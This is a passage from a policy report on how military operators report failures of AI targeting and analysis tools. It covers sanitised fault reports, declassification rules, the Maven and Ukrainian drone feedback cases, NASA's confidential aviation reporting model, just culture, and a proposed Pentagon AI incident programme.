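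Debugging inside the classified network may reveal the cause of a failure without making a repair possible. Retraining can require training data and large computers that the developer keeps outside the network, and the developer may not want to hand over its methods. Adding enough computing power inside the network is slow. Kane and Chaudhry estimate that accrediting Pentagon-owned facilities takes six to 18 months, or more than two years for classified or complex systems. Even the engineer's conclusion may be secret, because a finding such as "the detector fails at dusk" describes a weakness. The programme office should therefore ask for permission to release the conclusion as soon as debugging begins.

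### The ambulance report with the secrets removed

If no cleared engineer is available, the crew can write a sanitised report. The table reworks the crew's record of one error.

| Item | Sanitised entry | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | Low light, on a road | The exact light and terrain, and any way to find the log entry |
| Version | Detector 4.2, display software 7.0 | How soon after the update the error appeared |
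| Input | Video from a standard camera; image withheld | The chance to run the same image again |
| Output | Ambulance labelled "military truck" | Where the system drew the box, and so which part of the image it used |
| Stated confidence | Above 0.9 | Very little |
| Settings | Low-light mode off; alert threshold withheld | Whether a higher threshold would have hidden the label |
| Operator action | Rejected the label after enlarging the image | The red crescent that revealed the error |
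| Outcome | A second source confirmed an ambulance | What kind of source it was, and how reliable |
| Logs | Held by the programme office as case 17 | Direct access to them |

Deleting the mention of the red crescent may hinder the developer most. Ambulances in many Muslim-majority countries carry that emblem, so mentioning it would narrow down where the crew is working. But the detector may depend on medical emblems and recognise a red cross in poor light more easily than a crescent. An engineer who reads only "ambulance in low light" might test the detector on photographs of local ambulances, which have different markings, and find no fault.

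The crew can get round this by asking for a broader test than it needs:

> Detector 4.2 labels some ambulances as military trucks in low light, with a confidence above 0.9. It did so in about a quarter of our low-light sightings and rarely in daylight. Low-light mode was off. Please test ambulances with every recognised medical emblem. The programme office holds the original images as case 17.

This makes some extra work for the developer but doesn't reveal which emblem matters. The text still describes a weakness, so a reviewer might keep it at Secret. It would be useful even at that level, because a sanitised report does not have to be unclassified. A crew inside a special access programme can remove what identifies the programme and send the rest to company engineers who hold ordinary clearances and need to know about the fault.

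### Reproducing the fault without the secret images

The developer can also try to reproduce the error with unclassified photographs or computer-generated scenes. If this works, its engineers can experiment freely and discuss the results with anyone in the company.

If the detector labels every substitute image correctly, the developer may be tempted to close the case. The crew's detector got five of 20 ambulances wrong at dusk. If the true error rate were 25 percent and the substitute images were equally difficult, the chance of 20 correct labels in a row would be

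0.75^20 ≈ 0.003.

A perfect score would therefore suggest that the substitutes lack whatever causes the fault. But the crew's 25 percent is only a rough estimate. If the true rate were 10 percent, a perfect score would happen about 12 percent of the time on 20 images, but almost never on 100. The developer should test at least 100 images before drawing a conclusion.

The programme office can test the substitutes on the classified network, since moving files onto such a network is generally easier than moving them off. Staff load a set of unclassified photographs and note which ones the detector mislabels. The developer already has copies, so the office needs approval only to tell the developer which photographs cause the error.

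A similar method works for a language model. An analyst replaces the names, places and dates in a prompt with invented ones, then runs the new prompt several times because the answers may vary. If the model still leaves out the most important report, the analyst has a test case that may be fit for release. If the fault disappears, restoring the original details one at a time may show which one mattered. An outside engineer could not do this without the original prompt.

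Substitutes can also mislead the developer about whether a repair has worked. A corrected detector may handle computer-generated ambulances perfectly and still fail on real ones. Someone should run it on the original images inside the network before crews rely on it.

Error counts give away the least. A report of "five errors in 20 sightings in low light, one in 80 in other light" shows the developer where to start, but not the cause. Even counts can be sensitive, because the number of sightings may show how busy a unit is. A percentage hides that number but also hides the strength of the evidence, since 25 percent could mean one error in four or 100 in 400. Adding up a month's counts from several units protects each unit and keeps the sample size visible. Totals from Claude Gov's monitor would not replace these counts, because it scores the risk of prompts, not the accuracy of answers.

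### Who may approve release

Removing the secrets from a report does not give an operator the right to send it. Under Executive Order 13526, a document that restates classified information has the same classification as that information. The people who may declassify the information are the official who originally classified it, that official's successor, a supervisor of either who has classification authority, and anyone to whom the agency has delegated the power in writing.

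Many sanitised reports need no declassification because they contain nothing secret. The crew should compare its draft with the programme's classification guide, which lists the facts that officials have decided to protect, and ask a security reviewer to confirm the result. If the guide does not cover the point, or the images came from another agency, the question may have to go to the originator. That can take time, so the programme office should name a reviewer and a deputy before the first failure and give them a deadline. Sending the original record to a cleared engineer over a classified network avoids declassification, and the agency only has to decide that the engineer needs to know what it contains.

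Section 1.7 of the order bans classifying information, or keeping it classified, to hide violations of law, inefficiency, error or embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection. An office therefore may not classify a fault to protect a favoured supplier from its rivals.

This rule is weak because it depends on the official's purpose, which is hard to prove. An official embarrassed by the dusk errors can truthfully say that an enemy could exploit them. The crew can respond by splitting the report. They can put the conditions in which the detector fails in a secret addendum, and state in the main text that a fault exists, which version has it and when the programme office first heard of it. Hiding the date on which an office received a warning is much harder to justify on security grounds.

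An official who breaks the rule can face sanctions up to removal from the job. Operators can cite Section 1.7 to challenge a classification decision, but it doesn't permit anyone to ignore the decision. An operator who releases classified material without approval can face prosecution, even if the material was improperly classified.

### Maven's developers and the 18th Airborne Corps

The best-documented case of direct contact between American soldiers and AI developers comes from the Maven Smart System, Maven's targeting software. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, developed it. Probasco's team at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended an exercise in June 2023.

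The corps and the companies worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and release. The cycles matched a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which units practised finding and striking targets, sometimes with live ammunition. Company engineers worked beside the soldiers, taught them the system and collected their complaints. Palantir's engineers also accompanied the corps on several deployments abroad. At least 21 companies took part, and a secure unclassified network helped new companies start quickly.

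When soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, they consulted the developers, who worked with them to improve it across different conditions. Probasco gives no error rates from before and after, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Resolving this kind of fault through a written report might have taken months. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. Another company, MORSE, ran continuous tests, so the developers were not the only judges of their corrections.

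Few units could easily copy this arrangement. The corps had the support of generals and of an officer, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who understood artillery, AI and contracting. Some companies worked before they had a contract, and others took part at a loss. Employees told Probasco's team that they cared about the mission, and there is no reason to doubt them, but a company that works for free also chooses which unit to help. A start-up may be unable to afford such work. Soldiers can also come to prefer a product because its engineers were helpful, as may have happened with Palantir's software in Afghanistan.

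Quick fixes can also go unrecorded. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the team behind Maven had managed its contracts successfully, but urged it to document its processes more thoroughly. That advice was mainly meant to help other buyers, but it applies equally to individual repairs. Unless somebody records which weather caused a failure and which version fixed it, a second unit cannot tell whether its own copy is still faulty.

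According to CSET, the Pentagon has since decided to make Maven a formal programme of record, which normally brings steadier funding and a permanent office. The exercises were still running in late 2025. But after years of close contact, there is still no current public measure of how well Maven works. The latest figures Kane and Chaudhry found are from the corps's 2024 evaluations, in which Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts did so 84 percent of the time. The gap may have closed since then. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the department cannot find out independently because it relies on vendors' benchmarks and cut the staff of its operational test office roughly in half in 2025.

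### Ukrainian units and drone makers

Ukrainian drone units deal with manufacturers even more directly. Crews send messages and video by phone, and company engineers visit units or work near the front. Russian jamming can make a radio link or navigation system useless soon after it enters service, so the manufacturer has to respond quickly with new frequencies, antennas or software. Many units also choose and buy some of their own drones, so a company that ignores complaints may lose a customer. An American crew doesn't have this influence over a developer that its department has selected.

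Secrecy is less of an obstacle in Ukraine because the enemy often already knows about the fault. If Russian jamming brings down a drone, Russia learns little from a report of the crash. Ukrainian crews still take a risk when they use phones, since an intercepted message can reveal a unit's position or the frequency the manufacturer plans to use next.

The Ukrainian system also favours units that are already doing well. Famous units attract more donations and more attention from manufacturers. Since 2025, units have been able to earn points for confirmed strikes and spend them on equipment in a state-run online market. A crew whose drones keep failing will earn fewer points, so the people with the most faults to report may have the least influence. Much of the public praise for the system comes from manufacturers and officials, who want to sell drones or attract investment. There is no reliable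 public count of how many reported faults manufacturers have corrected.

### Making direct contact safer

The Maven and Ukrainian cases suggest that crews should be able to speak to an engineer without waiting for a deficiency report to pass through several offices. They can file the report afterwards and include the engineer's advice. For a secret system, the conversation has to take place on a classified line with someone who has the right clearance, so the programme office has good reason to keep a list of such engineers and pay for some of their time. Paying them also lets the office send them to units that no company would choose to help for free.

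Advice and software changes need different rules. An engineer can safely suggest that a crew turn on low-light mode, provided the crew is allowed to change that setting. But if the engineer installs a fix only on that crew's workstation, that unit will be running a version nobody else has tested, and its later reports will confuse the people who read them. The fix should go through the programme office's tests and then to every unit with the fault. The first crew will wait longer for it but can use a workaround in the meantime.

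The company's engineer should not decide when a fault is closed. Engineers usually understand their product better than anyone in government, but their employer has a commercial interest in blaming the data, another company's software or the operator. The programme office can ask an independent tester to run the crew's saved images through the corrected version, and can give the crew the results before closing the case.

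## Confidential safety reporting inside a hierarchy

Every channel for reporting AI failures depends on operators being willing to describe what went wrong. Operators may keep quiet if a failure was partly their own mistake or would embarrass the officer who writes their evaluation. Civil aviation reduced this problem by sending reports to a body that has no power to punish anyone, and armed forces have copied parts of this arrangement.

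### Why subordinates stay silent

In a well-known 1966 hospital experiment, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 nurses and tell each of them to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug, twice the maximum daily dose on the label. Twenty-one set out to give it before an observer stopped them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test with a drug the nurses knew, and let them consult colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose. Both samples were small, and because the second study changed two things at once, it is unclear which mattered more. Operators of a secret AI tool are often closer to the position of the 1966 nurses, because they know little about how the tool works and have few people they may ask.

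Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote surveyed 1,751 crew members of a European airline for a study published in 2012. Respondents said they had spoken up in only about half of the situations where safety called for it. Captains stayed silent least often. Respondents' reasons for staying silent included fear of damaging a working relationship and fear of punishment. The survey relied on self-reports, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

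Evidence from armed forces is thinner. Whitehead, Jun and Waterson studied Royal Air Force (RAF) personnel in 2010–11 and again in 2016, after a fatal accident. They found a fear of litigation, a "can-do" culture and rule-breaking that had become normal. In a can-do unit, people take pride in working around a fault and may never think of reporting it. The researchers used methods such as interviews, focus groups and observation, which can identify barriers to reporting but can't count the reports each one prevented.

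Promising anonymity does not remove the fear of reporting. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. They cite research in which fear of identification and reprisal was a main reason people did not report, even in systems where only the reporter knew who wrote the report.

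### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

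The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can suspend them, started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to somebody else, and agreed to pay the space agency NASA to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out how it handles a report:

1. The reporter fills in a form online or on paper. A strip at the top holds their name and contact details.
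2. Two analysts read the report within five working days.
3. If it describes a hazard, they remove identifying details and send an alert to an organisation that can correct it.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify something.
5. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as a dated receipt and keeps no copy.
6. Analysts combine reports of the same event, enter the most useful ones in a public database without names, and destroy the originals.

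Once NASA has returned the identification strip, nobody can force it to reveal the reporter's name, because it no longer has the name. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

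NASA cannot correct hazards itself, but it can pass concerns on. In 2023 it relayed one about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. Most reports don't lead to an alert but help researchers find patterns. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. It received around 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000, for a total of more than 2.3 million. These numbers suggest that people in aviation trust the system, but NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented.

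The FAA gives reporters two kinds of protection. It will not use a report as evidence against them. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension when all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
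- The person reported the event to NASA within 10 days.

Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. If somebody reports one anyway, NASA forwards the report to the authorities with the name attached.

### The American safety privilege

After a serious accident, the US military may hold two inquiries. A safety investigation is meant to prevent future accidents, while a legal investigation gathers evidence for lawsuits, discipline and public release. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) requires different people to conduct them. The military must now hold both after a friendly-fire incident such as the Patriot shootdowns.

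A safety investigator can promise confidentiality to a witness who would otherwise hold back. The promise must be explicit and documented, and investigators may not offer it routinely. Nobody may then use the statement to discipline anyone or decide who is liable. Air Force investigators must explain this restriction to the witness before an interview, according to The Mobility Forum's *What Every Aircraft Maintainer Needs to Know* (2025). Investigators can make the promise after aviation accidents, friendly fire and mishaps "involving complex systems". That last category would plausibly cover mishaps involving an AI targeting tool.

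The promise protects the witness's statement but not the facts in it. If the witness tells a legal investigator the same thing, the safety privilege does not cover the second account. In a criminal trial, a judge may decide that fairness to the accused requires limited disclosure. Investigators are also not allowed to promise confidentiality in a joint inquiry with another country that would not give their report similar protection. This matters for AI tools that allies use together.

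Confidentiality also limits what others can learn from an accident. A developer must sign a nondisclosure agreement to see privileged findings, and its engineers may read the witness's statement only if they are directly supporting the investigation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Help Maintainers Better Understand Mishaps* reports that the service's own mechanics must likewise sign an agreement, and take annual training, before they can see the full findings.

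### Military reporting of everyday errors

Safety privilege applies to investigations after something has gone wrong. For smaller errors and hazards, the Air Force and Navy run aviation safety action programmes, in which crews voluntarily report their own mistakes. The Navy created its version in 2006, based on an FAA model, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *United States Marine Corps Aviation Safety Awareness Program*.

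The Department of Defense's *Aviation Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment Programs (AHIRAPs)* (2017) sets rules for confidential aviation safety reports. An official called a gatekeeper may contact the reporter for more details but must keep the reporter's name separate from the report. Commanders may not use a report to discipline or downgrade anyone, although they may order extra training. They may use it to investigate if it reveals a false statement or an intentional disregard for safety. These reports do not have safety privilege, so an operator cannot assume they have the same protection as a confidential witness statement.

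Falucho and Rennels (2020), two sergeants who handled reports for the Air Force's transport and tanker fleet, explain in *Risk Management* how their office decided what to remove from them. They deleted the location from a report about a crew that descended past its assigned altitude. They kept the location in a report about poor rest at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, because other crews needed to know where the problem was.

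About a third of reporters gave no name, which made some hazards harder to correct. One report described a headlamp left inside the fuel tank of a C-130 transport aircraft. The staff needed more details, but the sender had signed the report "Donald Duck". They could continue only because the sender happened to see their question on a page that tracks reports and got in touch.

Submissions have since fallen. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) reports that the same fleet submitted 688 reports in fiscal year 2024 and was on track for 543 in 2025, a drop of 21 percent. According to the article, the reason is unknown but could be fewer flying hours, too much paperwork or doubts about the programme's value. Some crews wrongly believe that only near-disasters are worth reporting, or that only the aircraft's commander may report.

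The Air Force also has a phone app for reporting hazards of every kind. The Air Force Safety Center's *SAFEREP App* says the app receives about 1,800 submissions a year, fewer than NASA now receives in a typical week. An ordinary submission goes through the major command to the local base, where the reporter's superiors may recognise it. Aviation personnel can choose a protected route inside the app, but an intelligence analyst with a complaint about a language model would have no obvious equivalent.

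### Britain after the Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel ignited on a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), by the lawyer who reviewed the accident, calls it "an accident waiting to happen" and traces its deeper causes to organisation and management. Ten years after his October 2009 review, the Military Aviation Authority recalled that it had blamed "a failure of leadership, culture and priorities".

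The review called for a culture in which people report errors, ask questions and trust their superiors to treat honest mistakes fairly. The Ministry of Defence created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying. British personnel must now report certain air safety occurrences, whereas the American action programmes are voluntary. Britain also set up a separate confidential scheme for people unwilling to use the normal route. A duty to report gives a junior crew member a good answer when a superior asks why they reported something, but it does less for the person who made the mistake. Whitehead and colleagues still found fear of litigation in the first phase of their research, which covered roughly the 18 months after the review. Leadership, publicity and training helped the RAF to change.

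### Just culture and an ignored warning

British psychologist James Reason argued that people will always make mistakes and that an organisation should encourage them to report honest ones so that it can improve its defences. This approach is called just culture. The Air Force's definition, which The Mobility Forum quotes, protects people who make decisions "commensurate with their experience and training" but does not protect gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

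This is hard to apply. Suppose the ambulance detector correctly labels a vehicle as an ambulance at dusk. An operator who has often seen it fail in this light rejects the label and marks the vehicle as a military truck. A second crew notices the red crescent before anyone fires, and the operator reports the mistake. The right response depends on why the operator rejected the label.

| What the operator did | Reasonable response |
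|---|---|
| Checked the original image and misread it | No punishment; examine the training and the display |
| Skipped a required check, as everyone in the unit does | Usually no punishment for the report; examine the rule and its supervision |
| Skipped the check because friendly troops were under fire | No punishment if the danger was real; plan for such emergencies |
| Knew it was an ambulance and rejected the label anyway | Criminal investigation |

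Skipping the check out of habit is the most difficult case. The Department of Defense defines intentional disregard for safety as a conscious decision to depart from directives or the flight manual for any purpose other than protecting the aircraft or people. Read literally, this definition removes protection from an operator who skipped the check to save time, even if the whole unit does the same. But a safety office needs to hear about a rule that everyone breaks. A common test is whether other people with the same training would have done the same in that position. If they would, punishing one operator leaves the cause in place. The test should not excuse a reckless unit, though, so a widespread habit should lead to questions for the unit's supervisors.

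A judge may also interpret "inadvertent" more strictly than the reporter expects. *Legal Briefing*, published by AOPA, an association of American pilots and aircraft owners, describes a pilot who took off and climbed into cloud without contacting anyone. The judge decided that the violation was not inadvertent because a prudent pilot would have foreseen the conditions. The pilot lost the protection of NASA's system and received a 240-day suspension.

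Automatic logs create a further problem for AI operators. According to Falucho and Rennels, the Air Force protects a reporter when the report is the only source of the information. The detector probably logs every label an operator rejects, so a commander could find the operator's mistake without the report, and a promise not to use the report would offer little protection. AI operators need something closer to the FAA's second protection, in which officials waive the penalty for an honest mistake if the person reports it promptly.

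The commander also has a practical reason to be lenient. Punishing this operator would teach others that accepting a wrong label is safer for their careers than rejecting a correct one. They would agree with the machine more often, and automation bias would get worse.

If someone had fired on the ambulance, the operator's decision would have been the same, but a different procedure would have applied. A confidential programme built on NASA's rules would not protect a report of the strike, and a legal investigation would probably follow. The operator could still speak to a safety investigator under a promise of confidentiality.

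### Choices for a classified AI version

Confidential reports are more useful than anonymous ones because analysts can ask the reporter questions. Anonymity is also hard to achieve on a classified network, where people normally log in under their own names. It would be sensible to take the name, use it for follow-up and then delete it, as NASA does. Operators who won't give a name could receive a random case number and use it to read and answer questions, so that follow-up wouldn't depend on luck, as it did with "Donald Duck".

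Wei and Heim found that reporting systems tend to earn more trust when the body running them has no regulatory power, and that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that could make it look bad. A programme office has the same incentive. The Air Force's existing practice is a compromise, since Air Mobility Command (2026), which runs the transport and tanker fleet, has its own headquarters staff issue guidance on confidential reporting programmes. For AI, a service's safety centre would be more independent of the units and of the office that bought the tool, and it already has the authority to sanitise privileged reports. Its analysts should have no ties to the developer, and a few need access to each special access programme before anything fails.

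The host also needs somebody to act on the reports it sends. In the Air Force programme, the staff responsible for a procedure or piece of equipment must answer every report about it in writing. A programme office should have the same duty, because operators who hear nothing back will probably stop reporting.

The reporting form should be on the network where operators already work, because they can't describe a secret failure on an unclassified phone app without leaking secrets or leaving out most of the detail. The safety centre should control the form and its access logs so that the unit's administrators can't see who opened it. On an air-gapped network, someone may have to carry reports out by hand. Operators could also leave only a name and a secure telephone number, as callers do under the Crescent Edge procedure. The database of reports may need a higher classification than any single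 report in it.

In a small team, a few details can reveal who wrote a report. If a secret programme has 40 operators at five sites, with two shifts of four at each site, a report that gives the site and shift narrows the possible authors to four. A report that gives only the shift leaves 20 possible authors, and one that gives neither leaves 40. If only one person on a shift controls the camera, mentioning the camera could identify that person.

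The host can withhold any account of an event unless a minimum number of people, such as ten, could have written it. It can also rewrite the report in its own words, wait until similar reports arrive, or combine several programmes in one bulletin. If the fault is urgent and waiting would be dangerous, the host can describe the fault and leave out the event. For example, "Check vehicle labels by eye at dusk" does not reveal that anyone made a mistake. When analysts need more information, they should question several crews so that they do not single one out. Sampling the logs regularly would also help, because colleagues could not assume that a person had revealed the problem.

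These measures can't hide the reporter from the two or three people who were present. The Department of Defense accepts that some mishaps are so distinctive that removing names and dates doesn't disguise them, and it does not release those reports. The host should therefore promise a very small team only that it will keep the reporter's name off the report and limit what anyone may do with it, and should admit that it can't stop colleagues from guessing who reported.

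The reporting system should accept near misses and minor doubts. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which about 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm, so a system limited to serious harm would miss most of the evidence. The reporting system should exclude crimes, deliberate violations and false statements, and send accidents to investigators. The form has to explain these limits before the operator starts typing. Someone outside the unit should decide whether a violation was deliberate, because the operator's commander may want to blame the operator for a fault in the tool. Analysts who find evidence of a possible war crime must preserve the report, even though they would normally destroy the original. Operators who want to report someone else's crime should go to an overseer, where different legal protections apply.

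Wei and Heim doubt that NASA's model will work for AI in general. When the federal rail regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. AI companies compete fiercely, share little technical information and have almost no unions to help run such a programme. Some of these difficulties matter less inside a defence department, which can order its own offices to take part and require developers by contract to cooperate, though it cannot force operators to trust the system.

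### What commanders object to

Discipline can still proceed on evidence from outside a report, though commanders may fear that people will use reports to escape punishment. A waiver like the FAA's would, however, rule out a penalty for an honest mistake. The Semper Admin Portal's *Safety Program* tells Marine commanders to handle discipline through a separate chain, because mixing it with safety information "taints both". Commanders also have a large part in making the system work, and the Mobility Forum advises them to say in advance which behaviour they will and won't accept, so that people don't have to guess after an error.

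Confidential reporting can keep a commander from learning which operator keeps making mistakes, and this objection is harder to answer because the commander is responsible for the unit. Training everyone on the shift may help without exposing anybody, and the commander can still watch people work. But a careless operator who reports honestly may stay in the job longer than one whom a superior catches. The FAA limits this risk by refusing to waive penalties when an event reveals a lack of competence. A military system could do the same, and move such an operator to other work without treating the report as misconduct. But if it did so often, operators who doubted their own skill would stop reporting.

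Commanders also worry about false accusations and large numbers of trivial complaints. Analysts can phone the reporter, compare the account with the logs and set weak reports aside. This takes skilled people, and a secret programme may have few to spare.

People outside the military may have the opposite concern, that confidentiality will shield commanders and programme offices from blame. Wei and Heim write that one system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, and suggest separate systems. If an AI-assisted strike kills civilians, safety investigators may learn why but be unable to publish their conclusions. A legal investigation then has to establish the facts independently, and it needs enough access to the model, the logs and the commanders' decisions to avoid blaming only the operator.

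## Pooling lessons across units and the proposed AI incident programme

Even when a safety office handles a confidential report well, crews elsewhere may never hear about the fault. Before the Minab strike, an analyst's note about changes at the site went unseen because the systems were not connected. Armed forces try to prevent this with lessons-learned systems, which collect lessons from units and share them with others. The Pentagon has planned a similar collection for AI failures since 2022, and in 2026 a House subcommittee proposed requiring one.

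### From one crew's observation to a changed manual

The Army founded the Center for Army Lessons Learned (CALL) at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 1985. At first CALL drew its lessons mainly from mock battles at the Army's training centres, where observers record what units do wrong. Later it sent teams to real operations to interview soldiers and gather documents. It published the results in handbooks and short bulletins, including one during the Iraq war on surviving the first 100 days of a deployment.

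The Joint Lessons Learned Information System (JLLIS) is a database that all the services share, with versions on unclassified and Secret networks. A user enters an observation, which covers what happened, why it matters and what somebody should do about it. The observation becomes a validated lesson once an expert has confirmed that it is accurate and useful to others. The lesson counts as learned only when someone has made a change and checked that it worked. For the ambulance detector, the process might run like this:

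1. **Discovery.** The crew enters its observation that the detector often mislabels ambulances at dusk.
2. **Validation.** An analyst finds similar entries from two other crews and asks a specialist to confirm the fault.
3. **Resolution.** The training school adds a dusk check to its course, and the programme office puts a warning on the screen.
4. **Evaluation.** Observers at an evening exercise see whether crews now open the original image before they act on a label.
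5. **Dissemination.** Other units receive a bulletin, ideally as soon as the specialist has confirmed the fault.

Resolution is usually the slowest step because the people who found the problem are not the ones who can make the change. A school is responsible for the dusk check and a programme office for the warning, and each has its own budget and priorities. A bulletin can go out in days, but nobody has to follow it. A change to doctrine, the official guidance on how forces fight, has more authority but can take years.

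A lesson about AI also goes out of date faster than one about a rifle. Advice to distrust version 4.2 of a detector at dusk may be wrong for version 4.3, which could work well at dusk and fail by day. Each AI lesson therefore needs a version number and a review date. Without them, a crew that searches the database two years later may follow advice that puts it in more danger.

### What ten crews can learn together

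Pooling can also turn weak evidence into strong evidence. Suppose an update triples the detector's true error rate from 2 percent to 6 percent. One crew's 100 sightings may not reveal the change, but ten crews that combine their checks have 1,000. They would expect 20 errors at the old rate and 60 at the new one, so an analyst could raise an alarm at 33. If X is the number of errors,

P(X ≥ 33) < 0.005 at an error rate of 2 percent, and

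P(X ≥ 33) > 0.999 at an error rate of 6 percent.

The alarm would rarely be false and would almost never miss the change. But the calculation works only if crews report the correct labels as well as the errors. The analyst also has to include every crew that kept a count, because the crews that complain are likely to have the worst results. Ten crews watching the same ambulances on the same evening would add much less evidence than the formula assumes.

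### Lessons that nobody applied

Lessons databases can be underused. GAO reviewed the military's lessons programmes in 1995 and judged their potential to prevent repeated mistakes "largely untapped". The services did not routinely analyse their records for trends, many people who could have used the lessons did not receive them, and follow-up was weak. In 2002 GAO found similar problems at NASA, which runs the successful aviation reporting system. Managers there did not treat the agency's database of lessons from its own projects as their main source of lessons. They cited a lack of time and a culture that made it hard to discuss mistakes.

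In 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticised the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" in American training and doctrine, which closely resembles what auditors found three decades earlier. This was a general judgement by politicians arguing for a larger budget, and they gave no figure for how many lessons the services had ignored.

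One reason is that the person who writes up a lesson does the work now, while a stranger gets the benefit later. Nobody is likely to notice a missing entry. A unit can also satisfy its headquarters by filing many observations, whether or not anyone reads them.

The Pentagon was not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases, including four by the Pentagon, across four agencies, and analysed 44 contracts and agreements. In April 2025, the White House budget office had told agencies to share what they knew through a common online repository. None of the four agencies was ready to do so, including the General Services Administration, which was building the repository.

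GAO's sample was too small to represent all government AI, and it studied how agencies buy AI, not how AI fails in the field. But some of the missing lessons would directly affect failure reporting, including GAO's examples of contract terms on data rights and testing requirements. A programme office that learned too late that it could not use its own images to retrain a detector could have warned the next office to negotiate for that right. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to require the collection of lessons.

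### The repository planned in 2022

In 2022 the Pentagon published a plan for "responsible AI", its term for making AI safe and trustworthy. It set out to build several tools, including a central collection of AI incidents. In November 2023 the department released a list of about 70 responsible AI tools. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong* reported that the list included the AI Incident Repository, but that staff could not use it because it was still in development. The department was also still working on guidance for responding to incidents, including a web application that would let users audit a system.

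In the meantime, the list directed staff to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases such as self-driving cars that hit pedestrians. A programme office can use it to learn how similar technology has failed elsewhere, but an operator can't enter a secret failure in it.

The department has not publicly announced that its own repository is open. The law firm Wiley Rein wrote in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (June 2026) that no federal programme comprehensively monitored AI incidents. The department may have a small or secret collection, but operators will send few reports to one that most of them have never heard of.

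The wider plan had also stalled. GAO found in October 2026 that 29 of its 64 lines of effort were incomplete. The responsible AI office was still badly short of staff, and a council where the services and agencies were supposed to discuss and resolve problems had stopped meeting. GAO recommended that the department's chief AI officer deal with the staff shortage and define who sits on such a forum, what they do and how often they meet.

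The plan's structure makes a shared repository difficult. The chief AI officer writes guidance, while each service or agency carries out its part with its own people and money. This may work for training, but a repository needs someone to run it and contributors who all describe failures the same way. The AI office also moved down the hierarchy in August 2025, from reporting directly to the deputy secretary to reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. One of its branches plans to gather and share lessons about responsible AI. GAO doubted voluntary progress enough to suggest that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations.

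Presidential directives have not created a shared collection either. The Biden administration's October 2024 framework for AI in national security told agencies to monitor their high-impact systems in use and to send the national security adviser an inventory of them every year. The inventory shows overseers which systems exist but does not record what went wrong. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, requires the department to end contracts with companies that restrict its use of their technology. That rule does not help an operator pass a warning to another unit.

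### What the House draft would require

In May 2026 a subcommittee drafted an AI incident programme for the annual defence bill, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Section 1501 would require the secretary of defense to set up one department-wide programme to report, track, analyse and correct AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It would cover development, testing and purchasing as well as use in the field. It would include intelligence agencies inside the department, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency, but not the CIA.

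An event would count as a "covered AI incident" if it met any one of four tests.

| An AI system… | Example with the detector | Where people could disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Causes unintended operational, safety or security harm | A crew accepts a wrong label and fires on an ambulance | Whether the detector or the crew caused the harm |
| Operates outside approved safety, legal or mission limits | It keeps labelling vehicles at dusk after the programme office has restricted it to daylight | Whether anyone had written the limit down |
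| Materially degrades mission performance or reliability, in real use or realistic conditions | Crews have to recheck so many labels that they fall behind | What counts as "materially", and compared with what |
| Could foreseeably have caused significant harm | A crew rejects the wrong label just in time | How serious the harm would have been |

The fourth test is the most valuable because it brings in near misses. A near miss qualifies only if it could have caused "significant" harm. The first test sets no minimum for actual harm, so even trivial harm counts.

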